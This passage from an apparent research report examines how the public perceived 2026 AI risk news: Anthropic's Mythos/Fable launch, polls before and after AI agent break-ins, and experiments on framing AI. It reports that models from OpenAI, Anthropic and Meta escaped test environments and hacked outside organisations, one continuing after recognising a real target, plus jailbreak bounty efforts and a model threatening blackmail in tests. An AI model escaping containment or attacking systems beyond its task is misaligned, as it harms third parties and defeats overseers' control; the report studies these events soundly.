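The names are part of the presentation too. Anthropic said in a footnote to its April announcement that "Mythos" comes from the Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative". A technology blogger objects in On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) that a mythos is a story people accept without checking, and so an odd name for a safety company to choose. "Fable" comes from a Latin word for something told, according to Spokes Wiki's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic announcement)*. It probably sounds gentler to an English speaker, like a children's story with a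 moral.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model under two names, but their safeguards and permitted users also differ. If people feared Mythos 5 more, those differences would give them a good reason to, so comparing reactions to the two would not isolate the effect of presentation.

### How the warning held up

The June release doesn't show that the April warning was false, because Anthropic never gave the public the version it had warned about. The released model, Fable 5, passes hacking requests to an older model, so the lack of a disaster after the release can't show what would have happened without safeguards.

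Anthropic offered $100 million in free use partly so that its partners would find and repair flaws. In June it reported that the partners had used the models to secure critically important software, but this is the company's own account. The three repaired flaws from April are stronger evidence because other developers had to accept that they were real before fixing them. They show that Mythos could find old and serious flaws, but not that there were thousands of them.

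People seeking rewards for breaking the safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that would get past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users, and the company took both models offline for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

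In April, Anthropic also predicted that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Events soon supported this prediction. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by August, OpenAI had judged that a different unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety rules. People could suspect that OpenAI's judgment of Astra was marketing, as they could with Anthropic's judgment of Mythos, but the break-in was an actual attack on another company.

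The warning therefore seems to have been broadly right about what AI models could do to software and how soon others would have similar models. The critics were right that Anthropic published too little for outsiders to judge the scale of the danger. Martin's view in April, that Mythos was a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world, has proved more accurate than the most frightening headlines or the claim that it was mostly hype.

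### Dread, competence and restraint

The announcement described a risk with many of the qualities that make people dread a technology. The flaws were in software that almost everyone uses, so nobody could easily opt out. One attack could harm many people, and ordinary users could not see or repair the flaws. Although the announcement reported no harm, it may also have had high signal value, meaning that people saw it as a sign of harm to come.

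Anthropic's decision to withhold the model could have reassured people by suggesting that somebody was in control. It might also have made the danger more believable, since companies rarely refuse to sell a safe product.

In the experiments with one-sided texts, reading that a technology such as nuclear power was high-risk also lowered people's opinion of its benefits. But the risks of nuclear power are side effects of making electricity, whereas the ability that makes Mythos dangerous also makes it useful. A security manager who reads that Mythos can break into any computer learns that it can probably find the security flaws in the company's own computers. The announcement could therefore raise both perceived risk and perceived benefit for the manager, while someone who only worries about their bank account sees mainly the risk.

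Research on ordinary products suggests that a warning can raise trust. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed people an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning. The warning reduced purchases when people expected to receive the cigarettes soon, but increased them when delivery was three months away. The researchers argue that the warning made the advertisement seem more trustworthy, and that this trust mattered more to people than the side effects when those effects seemed distant.

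Most people who read about Mythos couldn't use it yet, so something similar may have happened. Unlike smokers, though, the victims of a cyberattack haven't accepted the risk. Cigarette warnings also don't suggest that the product works unusually well. The experiment shows that a warning doesn't always put people off, but not whether Anthropic's warning increased trust in the company.

No published poll seems to measure how the announcement alone affected trust in Anthropic or fear of AI, or how many people had heard of Mythos by the end of May. If a poll found more fear in May than in March, it would be hard to tell whether the announcement or other news about AI had caused the rise. Later polls would be even harder to interpret, because the government's order in June, the break-ins in July and the industry's own calls for a slowdown in September could also have affected opinion.

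In August, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for encouraging the public's negative view of AI and asked him to present a more positive image, Kahn reports. Amodei replied in a post, which Willison (2026) quotes, that warnings were not the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades, and said that a "glitzy marketing campaign" wouldn't solve it. Neither man offered evidence that could separate the effect of warnings from that of older distrust of companies and governments.

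Baker's complaint that the warnings were bad for business and the charge that Anthropic uses fear as marketing could both be right if the warnings impress the companies that buy AI but frighten the people who live near AI data centres. Anthropic would then get most of the benefit, while the whole industry would share the harm.

An experiment could test this by showing people the same results for a model and changing only what the company did next. One group would read that the company withheld the model because it was dangerous, another that the company delayed the release because it lacked computing power, and a third that it released the model. Participants would rate the model's danger and ability separately, along with their trust in the company. Laboratory tests of messages about AI catastrophe have varied the wording of a warning, but the effect of the Mythos announcement may have depended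 just as much on who issued the warning and what they gave up.

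## The 2026 agent break-ins and what polls showed before and after

Most of the alarm about Moltbook and Mythos was about what AI agents might do in the future. In July 2026 the public learned that agents had attacked a real company without anyone telling them to.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had found an intruder in its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole break-in, but the company didn't know whose it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own models. During a test of their hacking abilities, they had left the closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

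Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta announced a similar case on 5 August. In September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another case involving OpenAI, and *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth involving Anthropic.

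### "Misconfiguration" or "rogue"

At first the companies mostly described the break-ins as security failures, while the press described them as escapes.

| Disclosed | Whose models | The company's words | Words in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | "unprecedented cyber incident" | "rogue", "broke free", "escaped" |
| 30 July | Anthropic | "harness and operational failure" | "went rogue" |
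| 5 August | Meta | "misconfiguration" | "AI agents going rogue" |

Anthropic uses "harness" to mean the software that connects a model to its tools. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) includes Meta's explanation. The phrase about Meta's agents "going rogue" comes from a CNN report, which ABC7 San Francisco published as *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

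Some headlines attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, including ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026, from the Associated Press) and Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). OpenAI's statement didn't use the word, so people who read only the headlines would have thought the company had admitted more than it had.

"Rogue" suggests that the models had turned against their makers or pursued aims of their own. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) likewise reported no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. But "misconfiguration" and "operational failure" leave out what the models did once they had internet access. One of Anthropic's models continued its attack after recognising that the target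 was real.

OpenAI's own language became more alarming within weeks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, called the models' behaviour "misaligned", meaning at odds with what their developers intended, and called the incident a "warning shot", a phrase critics had already used in July. Anthropic at first considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later reported that its newer models behaved harmfully much less often in a simulation of one incident, but still at "concerning rates". The press's wording was somewhat misleading about the models' motives, but the companies' first descriptions also made the problem sound more ordinary than it was.

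As with the Mythos launch, some people suspected that the frightening announcements were really advertising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's investors hear stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. OpenAI did mention "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" in its first statement. But it also admitted that it had failed to contain its own models, which could discourage customers from giving those models access to their files.

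Nobody seems to have measured how much the wording affected readers. As with "mad cow" in French newspapers, the frightening words appeared when the news itself was frightening.

### Limited damage, strong warning

The companies reported little damage. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected its own customers' data. Anthropic's most serious case involved a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data.

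The Hugging Face break-in nevertheless had signal value, because people took it as a sign of much worse to come. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that its immediate consequences were limited, but that observers considered it the first real case of people losing control of an AI system. He added that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

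The known damage hardly changed between Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and OpenAI's five days later. After the first, a reader could assume that a criminal had sent the agents. After the second, it was clear that nobody had sent them, and that one of the best-known AI companies had failed to keep its models inside a test.

The break-ins had features of both dread and the unknown, the two factors that together predicted signal value in the rating studies. The agents had acted outside human control, and Booth noted that the public still didn't know how long they had been running or whether they had worked together. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered hadn't noticed until the company told them. This is our reading, though, because researchers don't seem to have asked the public to rate the break-ins on those scales.

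People had good reason to take the warning seriously. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". OpenAI later found that one of its teams had noticed early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July hadn't understood what those signs meant. Like the Three Mile Island accident, the break-ins exposed failings that mattered more than the harm they did.

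However, the disclosures probably made the danger seem to be growing faster than it was. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found its three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Its incidents and Meta's involved the same outside testing company, Irregular, so they weren't fully independent signs of a trend. Someone following the news would have heard about three companies in just over two weeks, but might not have learned these details.

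Booth explains that new laws in California and New York require AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The laws do not consider an incident's signal value, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the break-in that many experts considered the most important warning so far.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

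The best way to see whether the break-ins changed opinion is to compare answers to the same question from before and after 21 July. Answers to different questions can differ widely even when nobody has changed their mind. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that in a poll around the start of June, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Fear didn't necessarily rise between the two polls, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

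Three series of polls have asked Americans about AI's overall effect in the same words more than once.

| Poll and answer | Before 21 July 2026 | After 21 July 2026 | Date unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | Below 39% | 36% (August), 39% (September) | |
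| Bentley-Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | | 39% (2026) |

Quinnipiac University Poll has the clearest before-and-after comparison. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, before the break-ins, showed that expectations of harm had risen by 11 points in a year. The September poll of the same name, taken after the break-ins, showed them 2 points lower than in March.

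Much of the earlier rise came from people who previously had no opinion. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 54% to 62%, and was 61% in September. The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the same year, so greater familiarity didn't make the public as a whole more favourable to AI.

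Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that the 39% in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll was the highest figure since the question was introduced in March. This series looks more like evidence of an effect, but the August poll came after OpenAI's disclosure, so the 3-point rise from August can't include the first reaction to it. At most, the rise could reflect later events, such as OpenAI's full report at the end of August or the cases that emerged in September.

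Opinion of AI has moved in both directions in surveys by Bentley University and Gallup. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The article doesn't give the 2026 interview dates, so the rise can't be treated as evidence of the break-ins' effect. Opinion was also about as negative in 2023, when AI agents were much less capable.

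### How much of a change a poll can detect

A poll's margin of error shows how far chance in the choice of respondents could plausibly move its result. Pollsters usually set it so that about 19 polls in 20 would come within the margin of the true figure. The margin for a change between two polls is larger, because chance affects both of them. For two separate samples, it is:

margin of the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

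Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults in September, with a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between the two polls is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The measured rise of 3 points is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion hadn't changed, chance would still produce a gap of at least 3 points about one time in six. To reduce the margin for the change to 3 points, Reuters/Ipsos would have to double both samples, to about 2,550 people each.

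Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If its other two polls were equally precise, the margin of error for each change between polls is about 4.7 points. The 11-point rise before the break-ins is far too large to be due to chance, but the 2-point fall afterwards could easily be due to chance. The true change between March and September was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3.

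The Quinnipiac results make it unlikely that the break-ins left expectations of harm much higher in late September than in March. They don't rule out a small rise, or a larger one in July that had faded by late September.

A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania could eventually provide a better starting point. It questioned 1,320 adults about AI between 16 June and 19 July, finishing two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Its margin of error is 3.48 points, compared with about 2.7 for a simple random sample of that size. The difference comes mostly from weighting, in which pollsters count some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other respects. The survey is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. If Annenberg repeated its questions, its two surveys would be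 much closer together than Quinnipiac's polls, which were six months apart.

### Other causes in the same months

The break-ins were only part of the news about AI that summer. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up government safety checks on the most advanced models before release. In August, OpenAI reported that it had paused some of its training and put its largest planned training run on hold. In September, Amodei called for slower AI development. Reuters reported that an Anthropic researcher had left his job that month because he feared AI could threaten humanity's existence. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

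A call to slow down from the head of an AI company might frighten people, because he knows more about the technology than they do and stands to lose money by slowing down. It might also reassure them that someone in charge is being careful. Both reactions could be present in the same poll and partly cancel each other out.

Worry about jobs had been growing since well before July. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, a larger rise than in general expectations of harm. Gallup found a similar change, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. People were also arguing about AI data centres in the months before the midterm elections on 3 November. If opinion had become more negative by September, jobs or electricity bills could explain the change about as well as the break-ins.

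National polls can't separate these causes, because the whole country experienced them at once. Comparing people who followed news of the break-ins with people who didn't would have the same self-selection problem as comparing people who have and haven't ridden in driverless taxis.

Researchers can get round this by using a survey that happens to be under way when the news breaks. They can compare people interviewed in the days before with people interviewed in the days after, when little else has had time to change. Annenberg's survey ended slightly too early to allow this for OpenAI's announcement. This method would capture only the first reaction, and researchers would have to check that the people who answered late didn't differ in other ways from those who answered early.

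Some of the causes were connected. OpenAI paused its training partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. If the pause made people warier, the break-in affected their opinion indirectly, and an analyst who removed the effect of all later news would underestimate the effect of the break-in.

### Demands for regulation

Quinnipiac's question about "day-to-day lives" may have been a poor measure of the reaction to the break-ins. Most people have no dealings with Hugging Face, and someone who uses AI to plan meals could be alarmed by the news and still expect AI to do them more good than harm. In September, after two months of headlines about rogue agents, 52% of Americans were still more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents, while 33% were more concerned about the agents.

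The break-ins may have had more effect on what people wanted governments and companies to do. The study of imagined accidents suggests that a break-in that did little damage but revealed a lot could increase demand for safety rules, perhaps without changing people's overall opinion of AI.

Polls taken after the break-ins found strong demand for caution. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

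None of these results shows an increase since July, because none can be compared with an earlier answer to the same question. Demand for regulation was already high in March, when 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. The 86% who supported independent standards in September were answering a different question, so the 12-point difference is very weak evidence that demand grew.

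The break-ins could also have made AI more important to people who were already worried about it. In the poll Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought it could end humanity but didn't name it as one of the two. Those voters could start to demand action without becoming more pessimistic. Asking voters for their two most important issues again after July would help to show whether AI had become more important to them.

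The companies' behaviour changed more visibly than the public's poll answers. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of its own incidents. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and restricted its models' internet access. Public pressure may have contributed, but both companies also had their own reasons to act. OpenAI's agents, for example, had also broken into parts of its internal network.

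Quinnipiac could test the idea about regulation by asking again whether the government is doing enough. If the share saying no rose more than about 5 points from March's 74%, while the share expecting harm stayed near 53%, that would be the first good evidence that people wanted more regulation without becoming more negative about AI in general. The poll still couldn't show whether the break-ins or Amodei's call had persuaded them.

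## Experiments that change how AI is described

Researchers can test whether a word such as "rogue" makes people more afraid of AI by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same technology.

### Human-like wording

Companies and journalists often describe AI as if it were a person, writing that a model "thinks" or "decides". Critics argue that this leads readers to misjudge what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes the views of Americans with no background in computer science.

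The researchers took excerpts from three published articles about large language models, the AI behind chatbots, and three about recommendation systems, which choose what a shop or streaming service suggests. Each set ran to seven or eight pages, and the researchers edited it into two versions. The human-like version used verbs normally applied to people and presented AI as acting by itself ("AI is crafting content"). The plain version presented it as a tool ("AI is being used to produce content"). A statement that nobody fully understands the models referred to how they "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version and to "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain one.

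Another group read excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI, including a report on tests in which an AI model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. All participants answered questions before and after reading. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test, which left 815 of 900 people.

The table gives three of the results. The last column compares people who read about catastrophe with people who read either version of the language-model texts.

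| Judgment, on a five-point scale | Human-like compared with plain wording | Change after the catastrophe text | Catastrophe text compared with language-model texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society (higher is more positive) | +0.03 | −0.40 | −0.5 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.03 | −0.32 | −0.5 |
| Concern about losing control of AI | +0.03 | −0.14 | +0.2 |

Human-like wording made almost no difference to any of these judgments. It also had no significant effect on whom people blamed for harm caused by AI or on whether they expected AI to match doctors and teachers.

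The catastrophe text made people more negative about AI's impact and less confident in testing. It may also have made them more concerned about losing control of AI. That concern appeared to fall in every group, probably because the researchers used more extreme statements in the second survey, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. But it fell less in the catastrophe group than among people who read about language models. Hou and colleagues found the evidence on control inconclusive, but they looked only at the change within the catastrophe group.

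### How a Bayes factor can support "no effect"

A study that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if wording has no effect / probability of the data if wording has some effect

For AI's impact on society, the Bayes factor was 8.21, meaning the results were about eight times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had some effect.

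To calculate the second probability, the researchers had to decide how large an effect to expect if there was one. They used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point, which gives about a one-in-three chance of an effect larger than half a point in either direction. A wide range of differences was therefore plausible if there was an effect, but only differences close to zero were likely if there was none. The observed difference was about 0.03 points, which was more probable if there was no effect.

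Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 89% confident that the wording has no effect (8.21 / 9.21). Someone who had been 80% sure of an effect should now be about 67% confident that there is none, because multiplying their starting odds of 1 to 4 for no effect by 8.21 gives about 2 to 1.

The Bayes factor depends on the effect size the researchers expected. When they halved that size, the factor for the language-model texts alone fell from 6.64 to 3.43. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a tiny one. Based on the published figures, the true effect of human-like wording on views of AI's impact probably lies between −0.08 and +0.13 points.

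The researchers do not always label their evidence consistently. They asked participants to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation, and reported "strong evidence" that people used more human-like language after reading about catastrophe. The Bayes factor for that result was 2.67, but elsewhere in the paper they treat values below 3 as inconclusive.

### Warnings and good news

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about the harm AI already does. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Three groups each saw five headlines with opening lines, one group's about catastrophic risks, another's about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about benefits.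 A control group saw none. To keep the style the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. Relative to the length of the scale, this rise is about half as large, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

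The researchers found no consistent sign that these headlines distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi simplifies the results a little by saying that respondents were "much more worried about present risks" than about future catastrophes. Respondents considered present harms more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally if they did happen.

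Longer texts can have larger effects. In an American survey experiment in May 2024, about 1,700 people read a mock news article of just over 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. Another 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone then rated AI's future impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on seven-point scales. The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the article on risks lowered it by 0.80. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply the same test to the control group. The remaining article readers may therefore have been more attentive than the control group.

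Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, also found that bad news had more effect than good news. They surveyed 2,142 Americans, most of whom first read a short text about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read nothing rated AI's environmental impact 8.5 on average. A positive text raised the average by 20.5 points and a negative one lowered it by 29.4. The texts weren't exact opposites, though, because the positive one was about saving energy in buildings and the negative one was about AI in general.

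The negative text also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. The affect heuristic could explain this if a bad feeling about AI's electricity use spread to AI as a whole. But people could also have reasoned that harm to the environment is bad for humanity.

Half of the texts in this experiment came from a scientist and half from a journalist, and the source made almost no difference. This finding may not apply to an AI company that warns about its own product, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because such a company is a less common source.

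### Content and style

The table shows each effect as a percentage of its scale's full range so that readers can compare the experiments. The comparison is rough because the questions differed.

| Experiment | What people read | Judgment | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like instead of plain wording | AI's impact on society | Under 1% |
| Hou and colleagues | Text on catastrophe | AI's impact on society | 10%, more negative |
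| Hoes and Gilardi, first experiment | Headlines on catastrophe | AI's capability to cause one | 7%, higher |
| Mock articles, 2024 | Article on AI's risks | AI's impact on daily life | 13%, more negative |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Text on AI's electricity use | AI's environmental impact | 15%, more negative |

By this measure, the warnings changed people's beliefs at least ten times as much as human-like wording did. A text's claims about AI's dangers therefore seem to matter much more than whether it describes AI as a person. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Hou and colleagues kept their edits small to preserve the meaning, while the catastrophe text differed from the others in almost every way. The catastrophe text also described AI in human-like terms, and nobody tested a version without them.

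Style and content are also hard to separate outside the laboratory. Readers learn different things about a break-in from the words "rogue" and "misconfiguration", so the finding that "thinks" has little effect does not mean the same is true of "rogue". The name "Autopilot" likewise seems to have affected what drivers believed the car could do.

In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication With and About AI*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found larger effects of wording, probably because the wording gave readers information about quality. In their first experiment, 862 people in Germany read a news article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Each version of the article emphasised either progress or risk, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

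The table compares average trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, with that of people who read the risk article without either description. The figures combine the effects in the researchers' statistical model.

| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Warm and empathetic | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Precise and objective | +0.48 | +0.43 |

The researchers report that the emphasis on progress increased trust by 0.43 points, but that figure applies only to the articles with neither description. With either description, the two articles produced almost the same trust. Averaged over all three rows, the emphasis on progress added only about 0.14 points.

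Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the descriptions reassured people who had read about risks and were redundant for those who had read about progress. If so, a company would gain most from calling its AI agent precise when the news about agents is bad. The evidence for calling it "warm" is weaker, because that effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Many participants may have answered carelessly. The researchers originally planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. This would have removed about three-quarters of participants, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the data.

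### Reading about a chatbot and talking to one

In a second experiment, Silva Luna and colleagues had 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either progress or risk, and then rate their emotions. The participants then asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to "Kai", which had a picture of a person and a warm style, and others to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a computer chip and gave brief, factual answers.

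People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai than with InfoBot, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but they didn't trust it more. Their trust in Kai was 0.15 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in the questionnaire from the simulator study of the car called Iris, a name and a voice made the car seem more human but didn't reliably increase stated trust.

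The article's emphasis had no significant overall effect on trust in the chatbot. People who had read about progress felt less fear, and people who felt less fear trusted the chatbot more. Together, these links account for a difference in trust of only 0.05 points. The result is still useful for the debate over the affect heuristic, because the article on labour shortages contained no information about the chatbot. However, the researchers did not vary fear directly, so some other effect of the article could explain the link between fear and trust.

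The two experiments suggest that enjoying a conversation with an AI system and trusting it are separate reactions. But they differed in topic as well as format, so they can't show that "precise" descriptions work only in articles and human-like ones only in conversation.

The experiment on investment advice in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* came closer to measuring perceived risk. Each participant asked a chatbot how to invest their savings and then rated how risky it would be to follow the advice. The researchers randomly varied three features of the chatbot: its picture (a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer), its name ("David" or "bot#156"), and its writing style (friendly or machine-like).

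Friendly writing made the adviser seem more human by 0.29 points out of seven and the photograph by 0.20, while the name made practically no difference. None of these features had a significant effect on trust. The finding that a human-like adviser lowers perceived risk by increasing trust therefore rests on correlations between people's ratings, and even these point in two directions:

- For each extra point of human-likeness that people saw in the adviser, their confidence in its competence was 0.218 points higher. Each point of that confidence went with 0.320 points less perceived risk, so this path lowers perceived risk by 0.070 (0.218 × 0.320).
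- Among people with equal confidence in the adviser, those who saw it as one point more human perceived 0.154 points *more* risk.

Together, the two paths give a rise of 0.084 points (0.154 − 0.070), so people who found the adviser more human saw slightly more risk on average. Among people who thought they knew little about finance, the path through confidence was stronger and the direct link was close to zero, so a human-like adviser may reassure beginners more than experts. Beginners who already trusted the adviser may also have come to see it as more human.

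### From beliefs to policy and action

People's views on policy changed much less than their beliefs about AI. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the negative text lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 29.4 points but raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by 5.4 points, on a scale of the same length. The positive text reduced that support by 4.2 points, which was not quite statistically significant. In the 2024 experiment with mock articles, reading about risks increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, and reading about benefits did not reduce it.

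These small effects make sense if people want rules for AI whether they expect it to do good or harm. Views on policy also seem to change more when the text is directly about the policy. Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling, for example, rose by 15.4 points after the positive text on energy savings in buildings. Someone who reads about an agent that deleted an inbox might likewise support compulsory approval steps without wanting to slow AI development in general.

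The positive text barely changed how much people intended to use AI (−0.6 points), although it greatly improved their opinion of AI's environmental impact. The negative text reduced intended use by 9.3 points.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would move people to act. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper's stated aim is to build public pressure for AI regulation. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

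Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its presentation. This agrees with the results on content and style, though the researchers tested only three messages per theme.

The ranking doesn't measure perceived risk. A person could find extinction terrifying and still choose a message about jobs because it seems more relevant to their life. Because people had to choose the least compelling of four messages, a message could also be ranked last even if all four were persuasive. The researchers counted survey choices rather than petitions signed or letters sent. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action.

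Differences between the studies may explain why existential risk did poorly as a campaign message while the catastrophe text had a strong effect in the experiment by Hou and colleagues. Participants in that experiment read several pages of argument and examples and passed a test on them, whereas the campaign messages were short. The questions also differed, which matters because a text can make someone more pessimistic about AI without giving them a reason to write to a politician.

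### One reading and many

The experiment on human-like wording may have missed an effect that builds up over years. Almost nine in ten participants had used chatbots, and most had probably read many articles in which AI "thinks" or "learns". Even the group that read the plain version had therefore already seen plenty of human-like wording, so the experiment measured only the effect of reading a few more pages of it.

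How much small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose a reader sees one human-like article a week, and each shifts their view by 0.01 points, far too little for these experiments to detect. The total effect levels off at the weekly shift divided by the share of the total that fades each week. If half fades each week, the total levels off at 0.02 points (0.01 / 0.5). If only 2% fades, it levels off at 0.5 points, slightly more than the fall after the catastrophe text. These rates are invented, and the experiments don't show which is closer to the truth.

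Because effects fade, an experiment can also exaggerate the effect of a warning. Hou and colleagues questioned people immediately after they had read about catastrophe. If the 0.40-point change halved each week, 0.025 points would remain after four weeks, about the same as the effect of human-like wording. Researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later to measure the lasting effect.

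Participants also give a text more attention than most readers would. Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50, made it hard to copy the text and tested them on it. Someone scrolling through the news might read only the headline. Asking the same questions before and after reading could also distort the answers, probably more for an obvious warning than for a subtle change in wording.

Most of the AI experiments gave each person only one side, so they show how far a message can move people who hear no reply to it. In the nanotechnology experiment, people read a paragraph on benefits and one on risks, and average opinion stayed almost unchanged. Outside an experiment, people also hear from the other side. Anyone who followed the Mythos launch could read Anthropic's warning and, soon afterwards, critics who called it hype.

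### Agents and real launch material

None of these experiments compared different presentations of an AI agent. Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues, and the researchers who used mock articles asked about AI in general. The chatbots that Silva Luna and colleagues tested only answered questions, and the investment adviser made recommendations but couldn't move money. The catastrophe text came closest to describing an agent, because it included Anthropic's report on how AI models behaved in simulated companies. The report's effect can't be separated from that of the two other warnings in the same set.

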